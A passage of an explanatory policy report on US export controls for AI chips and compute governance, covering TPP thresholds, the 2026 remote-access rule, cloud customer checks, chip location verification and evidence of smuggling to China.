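- A data center company that met strict security conditions could become a "validated end user". It then had its own allowance in each country, starting at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rising to 5,064 million in 2027.

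BIS explained the model threshold most fully. It called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It argued that controlling models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would achieve nothing, because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. It also said government experts agreed that the next generation of models would make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

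The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave less explanation for the chip numbers. It refers to "an extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models, but only for the validated companies. It set their allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the leading developers to need. For the small buyer's limit of 26.9 million, it says only that the quantity is well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. BIS intended the country limit to let companies develop any model short of the frontier, to reduce smuggling and to encourage companies to apply for validated status. It published no calculation for either limit.

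Dividing the TPP limits by the H100's TPP gives round numbers. The small buyer's allowance is 1,700 H100s, the country's is 50,000, and the validated company's schedule rises from 40,000 to 320,000. BIS therefore probably chose quantities of H100s first and then converted them to TPP.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small buyer, one year's allowance | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
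| Validated company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 days |
| Country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 59 days |
| Executive Order 14110 cluster | 1,600 million | 101,000 | 29 days |
| Validated company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 days |

The last column assumes that all the chips work as one cluster. In that case, only the small buyer's allowance would have kept a company well below 10^26 operations. A country that put its whole allocation in one place could have trained a 10^26 model in two months. BIS expected this kind of result, because it aimed to keep other countries a generation behind the leaders and assumed the leaders would soon be far past 10^26.

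An annual limit on each buyer is easy to administer, because the buyer certifies how much it has received and the exporter passes the certificate on. BIS counted purchases by the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. But twenty unrelated companies could each have bought 1,700 H100s and rented them to the same developer. Installed at one site, those 34,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 86 days. The allowance also renewed each January, so a single buyer could have accumulated 5,100 H100s by the third year.

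The country limit had the opposite fault, because it added up chips in hospitals, banks and universities that would never work together on one job. It could have blocked whichever of these buyers ordered last, even if nobody in the country was training a large model. The total also left out validated companies' chips and chips that arrived before 2025. It appears to have left out sales under the small-buyer allowance too, because BIS intended to count only the chips it had licensed.

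One clause joined the two halves of the rule by applying the training threshold directly to the use of chips, without converting it to TPP. A buyer in a low-risk country had to certify that it would not, without permission, rent out its chips to companies from outside that group to train a 10^26 model. To keep that promise, the buyer would have had to estimate its customers' training compute.

BIS never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, telling the Senate that the rule had sent 120 countries a message that they couldn't count on American AI. Chipmakers argued that the rule could push buyers towards China, and the European Commission objected that it relegated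 dozens of countries to second-tier status. Better TPP figures would not have answered these complaints, because they were about sorting countries into groups.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule eighteen months later, in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA quotes BIS's statement in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

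### H200 sales to China and a withdrawn draft

While the status of the Diffusion Rule was unresolved, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its export limits for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips exported from the United States to users in China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

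BIS names two chips that fall within the limits, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above existing products. Nvidia's next-generation B200 is well over both limits.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. TPP doesn't include it, although low bandwidth can leave a chip waiting for data instead of calculating. The H200 and H100 have the same TPP, so a limit based on TPP alone would treat them the same, even though the H200 has about 40 percent more memory bandwidth. The extra bandwidth helps most in inference, where the chip fetches a model's weights repeatedly to produce one token at a time.

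The rule also caps volume by requiring exporters to show that the aggregate TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half the aggregate TPP of that product that US customers have received since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' speed and bandwidth. Other conditions cover the buyer's security and its customers.

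BIS says the cap is meant to protect American supply and keep China's computing capability below that of the United States, and does not mention any training threshold. If US customers had bought a million H200s, exporters could apply to send China half a million. Together in one cluster, those half a million chips would perform 10^26 operations in about six days. BIS can still refuse any application, so the real limit depends more on officials' decisions than on the formula.

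In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft proposal that would have set different conditions for different quantities of chips, counted in units of Nvidia's GB300. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes fast approval for up to 1,000 chips, and advance authorization and on-site inspections for medium-sized installations. If one organization wanted 200,000 or more chips in a single country, its government would have had to negotiate with Washington, and the operator would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

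At about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 1,000 GB300s would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, while 200,000 would need about six days. The top level was therefore far above what a 10^26 model requires. A limit stated as a number of one company's chips is easy to understand, but a regulator needs a conversion such as TPP to apply it to any other chip.

### Who falls between the two halves

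A few cases show how the thresholds of Executive Order 14110 apply. All are hypothetical except Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

| Case | Over the model threshold? | Over the cluster threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 H100s at one site train a model for 60 days | Yes | Yes |
| 32,500 H100s train a model for 90 days | Yes | No |
| 60,000 H100s at each of two linked sites train a model for 60 days | Yes | No |
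| 33 H100s train a biology model for 90 days | Yes | No |
| 120,000 H100s run finished models for customers | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, trained on up to 16,000 H100s | No | No |

In the cases that exceed only the model threshold, the government would have relied entirely on the developer's own report. The biology case is the most extreme, because a run of 10^23 operations needs so few chips that no practical cluster threshold could identify it. The order set no corresponding hardware threshold for such runs.

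The owner of a cluster used only for inference would also have had to report it. The report was arguably still useful, because the owner could have switched the cluster to training at any time. The burden was also light, since the order asked for only a few facts. Covering so many harmless sites would have been harder to defend if the same threshold had triggered a ban or a license requirement.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. The 16,000 chips used could have reached 10^26 operations in about six months while remaining far below the cluster threshold.

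The Diffusion Rule left different gaps. Its chip limits would have allowed a company in a middle-group country to train a model using 10^26 operations on a licensed cluster of 50,000 H100s. The company would then have needed an American license to send the weights abroad, because BIS extended its control to foreign models trained on the chips it regulates, but the control no longer applied if the company published the weights. A developer that trained the same model on 217,000 H20s would apparently have escaped both the chip limits and the control on weights, since the H20 was below the per-chip limits and the control on foreign weights depended on the kind of chip used.

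By contrast, a cloud company in the same country that wanted 3,000 H100s for inference would have needed a license, even though such a cluster would take more than two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations.

### What happens as chips get faster

A cluster at the executive order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s takes 29 days at 40 percent utilization to reach the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations, whatever chips it contains. Faster chips let more companies afford such a cluster because it needs fewer of them. The B200 runs at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 44,000 of them would match 101,000 H100s. Both thresholds would therefore have covered more companies every year unless the Commerce Department raised them.

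The TPP limits shrink in the same way when measured in chips. With B200s, the small buyer's limit falls from 1,700 chips to about 750, and the country's from 50,000 to about 22,000. The limits still allow the same computing power, but it falls further behind what the leading developers use. BIS tried to allow for this by scheduling an eightfold increase in the validated companies' limits over two years. But it fixed the country limit for three years and left later years to an annual review that never took place.

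A TPP limit has an advantage over a plain speed limit because a chip's TPP stays the same when the chip gains speed by using shorter numbers. If officials counted 8-bit speed, an owner whose chips run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit would cross the order's cluster threshold with half as many chips, but those chips would use up no more of a TPP allowance.

The per-chip threshold of 4,800 has not changed since 2022. The H100 was at about three times the threshold, and the B200 is at more than seven times. The gap between the best chips and those available to a country that can buy only below the threshold therefore widens with each generation. A government can relieve the resulting pressure by choosing a newer product and setting a second limit to fit it, as the exception for H200-class chips shows.

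Limits stated as shares don't need this kind of updating. Under the Diffusion Rule, a validated company from a low-risk country could place at most 25 percent of its computing power outside the low-risk countries, and at most 7 percent in any single country outside that group. The cap on H200 sales to China is also a share, but it is calculated separately for each product. As American customers move to newer chips, their total H200 purchases will stop growing, and so will the amount that exporters may send to China.

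The Diffusion Rule exempted a closed model if it took less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model. As published models improved, the effective threshold would have risen above 10^26 without a new rule. The chip limits did not adjust this way, so a stronger published model would have allowed more model weights to be exported but left every TPP allowance unchanged.

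## Making data center and cloud operators check their customers

An export limit applies when a chip changes hands. After that, the data center operator knows the most about how the chip is used. When a developer rents computing power, the operator signs the contract, assigns the chips and sends the bill.

An operator can use the number of chips and hours billed to work out the most operations a customer could have performed, without looking at the job. But it may not know what the operations were for. Customers often install their own software and encrypt their data, so training and inference can look the same on a bill.

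The operator's records, and its power to disconnect a customer, help a regulator only if the operator and the developer are different companies. xAI trains models on chips in its own data center, so a regulator would learn nothing about that training by requiring operators to check their customers.

### Proposals for customer checks

Banks have to identify their clients, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) proposed similar duties for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The US government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt most customers and adjust it as the technology changed. For customers above the threshold, providers would keep records and report those who were high-risk.

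Egan and Heim expected the scheme to warn the government of sudden advances in AI. They also expected it to close a gap in export controls that let companies rent restricted chips they couldn't buy. They thought rentals were easier to control than sales because a government can limit a customer's computing power and suspend access at any time. Other countries would have to adopt similar checks, or customers could rent elsewhere.

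Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives compute providers four roles:

- As securers, they protect AI models and infrastructure from theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they hold information that helps the government see who is using large amounts of compute.
- As verifiers, they check what customers are doing.
- As enforcers, they act against customers who break the rules, for example by cutting off access.

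Heim and colleagues argue that providers already have most of the data they need to tell whether a large job is training or inference and how much compute it used, without reading the customer's code or data. They saw Executive Order 14110 as a start on record keeping and explored how the government could add verification and enforcement. Both would require much more of providers than record keeping does. Providers can report their figures after a training run, but to enforce a rule they have to decide whether a paying customer may start or continue one.

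### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of the people who ultimately own those customers. The requirement would also have applied to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

The proposal would also have required providers to tell the department when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. The interim definition of such a model used Executive Order 14110's thresholds for training compute and cluster speed, so a provider would have had to recognize when a rental was large enough for such a run. The requirement was close to what Egan and Heim had suggested, except that it covered only foreign customers.

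The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so the department could still have required them, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule now in force has a different origin. From 2022, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this demand for rented chips to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that its export regulations did not apply to providing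 computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

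The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. BIS explains in a footnote that this follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The term doesn't imply a machine smarter than people, and the rule counts software that suggests products in an online shop as an "SI tool".

#### What triggers a license

The new § 744.24 of the export regulations requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the supplier knows they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, restricted companies with access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

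A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted too.

The limit is about 758 H100s, or only four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system by National Law Review's calculation. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no license exceptions. The rule still applies if the chips are installed in a foreign-made server.

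WilmerHale notes that an operator can need a license even if it had no part in importing the chips. If a data center begins to give restricted companies access above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires authorization. Data centers that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. Two linked sites that each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company would together exceed the limit. The same company could apparently rent 700 from each of three unrelated operators without exceeding the limit at any of them. It would then have 2,100 chips, but would struggle to train one model across all three sites.

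It is less clear how to add up the capacity rented by different customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in one building. Each has about 1.6 million TPP, and together they have about 15.8 million. WilmerHale describes the calculation as counting the access that restricted companies receive, which suggests adding all ten together. Katten refers to access for "a" restricted company and advises operators to track each customer group separately. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS aggregates capacity.

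BIS also reads an older control, § 744.23, as covering some rentals. Since 2023, that section has required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with a headquarters or ultimate parent in one of the restricted countries. BIS now says this includes a data center where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of total compute. This test can apply to a much smaller site. For example, a Chinese company that rents 400 of a data center's 500 H100s has only about half of the 12,000,000 TPP but 80 percent of the compute.

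#### What the supplier has to find out

Under export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. To show that it lacked knowledge, the supplier must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. Those checks must cover whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. BIS wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off businesses.

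If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is prohibited unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives operators a strong reason to check their customers, because an operator that doesn't may be unable to buy more chips.

The ownership check is broader than the license requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) merges the two, describing the license requirement as covering any customer that Chinese persons own or control. In the wording that other firms quote, the requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A data center's checks would therefore have to identify a Singaporean company with a large Chinese minority shareholder, but serving that company might not require a license. Holland & Knight's *Controls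 In The Cloud* (2026) says BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership.

Suppliers that ship without a license must also notify the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use will require one.

#### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centers that were already giving restricted companies access above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license or face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which prohibition such a license would lift.

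The rule exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users. BIS does not consider these systems a comparable security threat. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content do not qualify for the exemption. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it has made.

The exemption has no end date, but Katten found that BIS contradicts this elsewhere in its explanation of the rule, writing that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it. The exemption may also be hard to enforce, because a customer could use the same chips to train a language model, and an operator that can't see the workload would have to take the customer's word that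 it hadn't.

### The extra license countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. This requirement doesn't depend on the 12,000,000 TPP limit or on who will rent the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

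Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month. According to National Law Review, the reports must include the product, its TPP, the quantity and the parties' ultimate parents. These reports would give BIS a running count of the chips that American companies install in the five countries.

Law firms disagree about whether the new license requirement covers the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight says it does, with an exception for approved recipients. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and BIS's own summary of the rule list only the other five countries.

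An earlier rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), probably explains the difference. In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a more favorable country group but continued to require licenses for advanced chips, except for government agencies and approved companies. It did so under the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which it enforced only for certain destinations. When BIS removed the worldwide requirement in November, it would have had to name the UAE separately to keep the existing arrangement. If this explanation is correct, Holland & Knight are right that the text is new, but buyers in the UAE have much the same duty as before.

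Even an approved company in the UAE may need a license to serve Chinese customers. BIS said in July that approval does not override the controls on end uses and end users in part 744 of the regulations, which includes § 744.24.

### One rental request

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data center in Malaysia with 5,000 H100s. A software company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 of them for 90 days to train a language model.

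The operator asks who owns the customer and learns that its ultimate parent is headquartered in Hangzhou, China, which makes the customer a restricted company. The 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, above the limit, and a language model doesn't qualify for the recommender exemption. The operator therefore needs a license from BIS before it can serve the customer, even though it imported the chips lawfully and nobody is moving them.

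Suppose the operator also orders more chips. Its supplier will ask how it checks its customers, and if the operator won't say, the supplier has to presume a prohibited use. The new chips also need a license simply because they are going to Malaysia and the buyer isn't American.

Small changes to the request can alter the result:

| Change to the request | Does the operator need a license to serve the customer? |
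|---|---|
| The customer rents 700 chips | Not under § 744.24, if no other restricted company uses the site |
| The customer rents 700 chips here and 700 at a linked site | Yes |
| The customer rents 700 chips at a data center that has only 1,000 | Not under § 744.24, but probably under BIS's reading of § 744.23 |
| The customer uses the chips only to recommend products | No, if the supplier reports to BIS |
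| The customer's ultimate parent is in Paris | No |
| The parent is in Paris, but the customer is training the model for a company in Shanghai | Yes |
| The data center is in Virginia | No |

In the last row, § 744.24 doesn't apply because a chip installed in the United States hasn't been exported, as National Law Review explains. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same 1,000 chips from an American data center without triggering the rule. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify this customer.

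### Capacity instead of training operations

BIS says the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. However, the license requirement depends on the speed of the chips and on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, not on how many operations the customer performs or whether it trains a model.

At 40 percent utilization, the customer whose owner is in Hangzhou would perform about 3.1 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than a third of the EU threshold. A French company could rent all 5,000 chips for 180 days and perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, about three times the threshold, and the operator would not need a license under § 744.24.

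Because the limit doesn't specify a time period, a Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s for a single day would far exceed it, even though it could perform only about 3.4 × 10^23 operations in that time.

A capacity limit makes more sense given that BIS also wants to stop restricted companies from running advanced models for military and intelligence purposes, such as cyber-espionage and weapons development. A count of training operations would not cover that use. Capacity is also easier to check before a rental starts, when there are no operations to count.

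The rule could still help with checking training compute. Operators now have a reason to find out who owns each customer and how much TPP it uses, and they could combine this information with the hours they bill.

### Objections and replies

Companies have complained most sharply about BIS's reading of the older control, § 744.23. BIS says the control "has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips, and that anyone in violation should report it voluntarily. National Law Review treats this reading as a retroactive ban on a business that many companies thought was legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data center projects "contestable".

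The 2009 and 2014 advice gave companies good reason to think that renting out computing time was allowed. In BIS's defense, the words "for an entity" have been in the regulation since 2023, and an exporter that supplied a data center built for a single Chinese customer might have seen the risk. According to Mondaq, BIS also issued guidance in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement was still in force, but that guidance was about chips going to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in third countries, not about rented computing time.

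BIS may also lack the legal power to impose some parts of the rule. Its powers cover exports of goods, software and technology, and WilmerHale doubts that they extend to a foreign company's computing service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hasn't become law.

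BIS ties the duty to check customers to the chips. It requires a license to ship the chips, or for the operator to change how it uses them later, and calls this a logical extension of existing controls. That argument is weakest for the 90-day provision, which appears to require a license to continue a service that uses chips already installed.

Compliance will cost money even where no license is needed. Katten advises operators to screen their customers' owners, write audit and termination rights into contracts, and track each group's total processing performance (TPP) across linked sites. It also recommends that lenders make checks. WilmerHale considers the limit low because the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import more than twice as much without a license. Still, Katten expects data centers in places such as Europe to keep buying American chips for ordinary customers, and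 an operator with no large Chinese customers should need only the screening.

The checks also raise privacy concerns. Information about a customer's owners may pass from the operator to a chip supplier, and from there to the US government. Heim and colleagues identified balancing confidentiality and risk reduction as a critical challenge for this kind of oversight. They proposed relying on data that providers already collect, such as chip counts and hours. That works for estimating compute, but this rule also requires information about who owns the customer and, in some cases, what the customer is doing.

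The hardest practical problem is identifying the customers of an operator's customers. An operator may rent to a French company that resells the capacity, trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it. Checking who owns the French company would not reveal any of this. According to Holland & Knight, when a company trains or provides models for a restricted company, BIS counts its access as access "for" the restricted company.

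Katten proposes contracts in which the operator would require customers to declare what they are using the chips for and prohibit them from reselling capacity to restricted companies. The knowledge standard gives some protection to an operator or supplier that asked reasonable questions and received a false answer. But this doesn't help BIS find the Chinese company, and a dishonest reseller could sign the contract and ignore it.

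### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Since July 2025, Malaysia has instead required companies to get a permit before they export or transship American AI chips. The government now also plans to require disclosure of chip imports and power use.

Power use would provide a rough check on reported chip counts. If a data center reported 2,000 H100s but drew 10 megawatts, that would be enough electricity for about 6,000 of them, including cooling and other overheads. Inspectors could then ask whether it had undeclared chips or many ordinary servers. The check would work best at sites that contain little besides AI chips.

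Import and power figures would not show who was renting the chips or whether the chips were being used to train a model. A data center serving a Malaysian bank could report the same figures as one serving a Chinese AI developer. Malaysian officials would also need the operators' customer records to tell the two apart.

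## Keeping track of where the chips are

Operators can check their customers only at data centers that the authorities know about. Suppose a company buys 10,000 H100s through a reseller and installs them in a building no regulator has heard of. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could reach the EU threshold in about a month and 10^26 operations in under ten months. Unless the developer reported it, the authorities would have no record of chips or hours showing that a large training run had taken place.

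A regulator that wants to use hardware to check training compute needs an inventory of which chips exist, who holds them and where they are.

### A registry of chips

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Before anyone had built one, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reported that there was no way to know where an AI chip was or who owned it once it had left the country.

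BIS already has some of the data needed to track chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that license applications and export filings list quantities and end users. But these records give a running total of past shipments and don't show what is at a site today. Only data centers with "validated end user" status must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

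Resale makes chips harder to track. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but many pass through a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, then a distributor, then one of many small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it plans to divert them. To stay accurate, a registry would need an update at every resale, including those between two foreign companies, and some governments may not cooperate.

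Small gaps in a registry can matter a lot. If there were a million H100s abroad and the registry accounted for 95 percent of them, the missing 50,000, brought together, could perform 10^26 operations in 59 days. A registry also records only where chips are supposed to be, so someone has to check that they are there.

### Company statements and inspections

The weakest check is a statement from the company that holds the chips. US lawmakers call this an "attestation", though engineers use that word for a signed statement produced by the hardware itself. An American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia, for example, might certify once a year that it still has all its chips. Such a company has a lot to lose by lying to the US government, but a shell company set up to buy chips and disappear does not.

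An auditor can test the statement by tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents or use complicated ownership structures to hide.

Inspectors who visit the data center can compare the serial numbers on the machines with the registry without checking every chip. Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips and 1,000 are missing. If an inspector picks 50 serial numbers at random from the site's full list, the chance that all 50 chips are present is 0.9^50, or about half a percent. If only 100 chips are missing, that chance rises to about 60 percent. Sampling is therefore good at finding bulk diversion but can easily miss a small theft.

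Fake machines can fool an inspector who checks only serial numbers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men shipped servers to China and then placed non-working copies in a facility, with real-looking labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. These are allegations, but they give inspectors good reason to switch the equipment on. A working chip can confirm its identity with a cryptographic key, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

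Visits are expensive, and BIS has few staff for them. An auditor can instead direct an employee around the data center by live video, asking without warning to see particular racks. This costs less, but the company could try to replace the video with an AI-generated feed.

Avellar and Grunewald also discuss random return requests, in which BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Owners already replace failed chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s, about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. A smuggler might fly a single chip back from China in 48 hours, but doing so repeatedly would be difficult and conspicuous.

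### Timing a chip's reply

A timed signal checks a chip's location without anyone visiting it. The method relies on "landmark" servers, which are trusted computers at known locations, and works as follows:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number, called the challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key unique to that chip and sends the reply back.
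3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, so it knows which chip's key produced the reply. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest possible distance between itself and the chip.

The last step uses a simple formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

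Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. It could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or part of Indonesia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of tracking as highly feasible but relatively imprecise. Low precision is acceptable for checking only whether a chip has crossed into a distant country.

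The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If signing alone took 4 milliseconds and the server didn't allow for it, a chip in the next room would appear to be up to 400 km away.

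Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within all of their circles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls combining the distances a technical challenge in itself, and suggests that internet providers could help by sharing network details. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals are too easy to fake and often can't get through a data center's walls.

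An operator can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Making it look closer is harder. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than light in fiber, so a smuggler with a radio link could make a chip look closer than it is if the regulator assumes fiber speeds. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed, which raises the 1,000 km in the example to 1,500 km and still rules out Hainan. A fast private cable could also mislead a regulator that estimates distance from typical internet delays, which are longer than the physical minimum.

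Theft of the key is a more serious problem. If a smuggler extracted a chip's secret key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen. Someone who took control of a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

The method is cheap by the industry's standards. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on IAPS's work, give a similar sum for the chip software alone and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The $12.5 million figure is for a network that works at scale.

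### What a located chip doesn't reveal

A chip can reply only if it has power and a network connection, so this method can't locate chips that are in storage, in a shipping container or deliberately kept offline by their owner. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, before a chip comes online at its declared destination.

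If one chip doesn't reply, it is probably broken or has a network fault. But if 1,000 chips sold to the same new company never reply, diversion is a much better explanation. The regulator can notice this pattern only if it has a registry of the chips that should have replied.

A reply also doesn't identify the chip's user, who may be renting it from another country, or show whether the chip is training a model or running a finished one.

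Each method has gaps that another can fill. Avellar and Grunewald rate timed signals and on-site inspections as highly effective. They would use timed signals continuously, video for periodic checks, and on-site inspections for risky exports or suspicious results.

### The evidence of smuggling

The number of smuggled chips is uncertain because the evidence comes from criminal cases, trade records and journalism, and each covers a different part of the trade. Most of the evidence is in dollars rather than chip counts, so the conversions below assume $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server's cost, and treat each chip as an H100. The results are rough because smugglers' prices vary.

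The Justice Department has brought several cases. In November 2025, it indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia. The Super Micro case followed in March 2026 and involved billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to a congressional committee's statement in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The charges and amounts in an indictment are prosecutors' allegations.

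In December 2025, the department announced that it had shut down a smuggling ring that exported at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to a letter from Rep. Amo's office. At the assumed price, that is about 4,000 chips, which together could reach the EU threshold in about 73 days.

Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. That would be around 25,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about four months if they were all in one cluster. Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000.

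Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS studied transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified only $13.4 million of Nvidia processors moving through regional trade routes. This is less than 2 percent of the Financial Times figure. The two totals don't necessarily conflict. Trade records are least likely to reveal smugglers who falsify their paperwork well, so the C4ADS figure is best read as a minimum.

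Nvidia's position on chip diversion has changed. In 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was describing the diversion that authorities and the press had found as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That may be true, but a developer doesn't need a large share of a country's chips to cross a training threshold.

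#### Megaspeed

The largest case so far involves Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, and remains unresolved. C4ADS linked the company to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, but that figure doesn't show how much of the hardware, if any, went to China.

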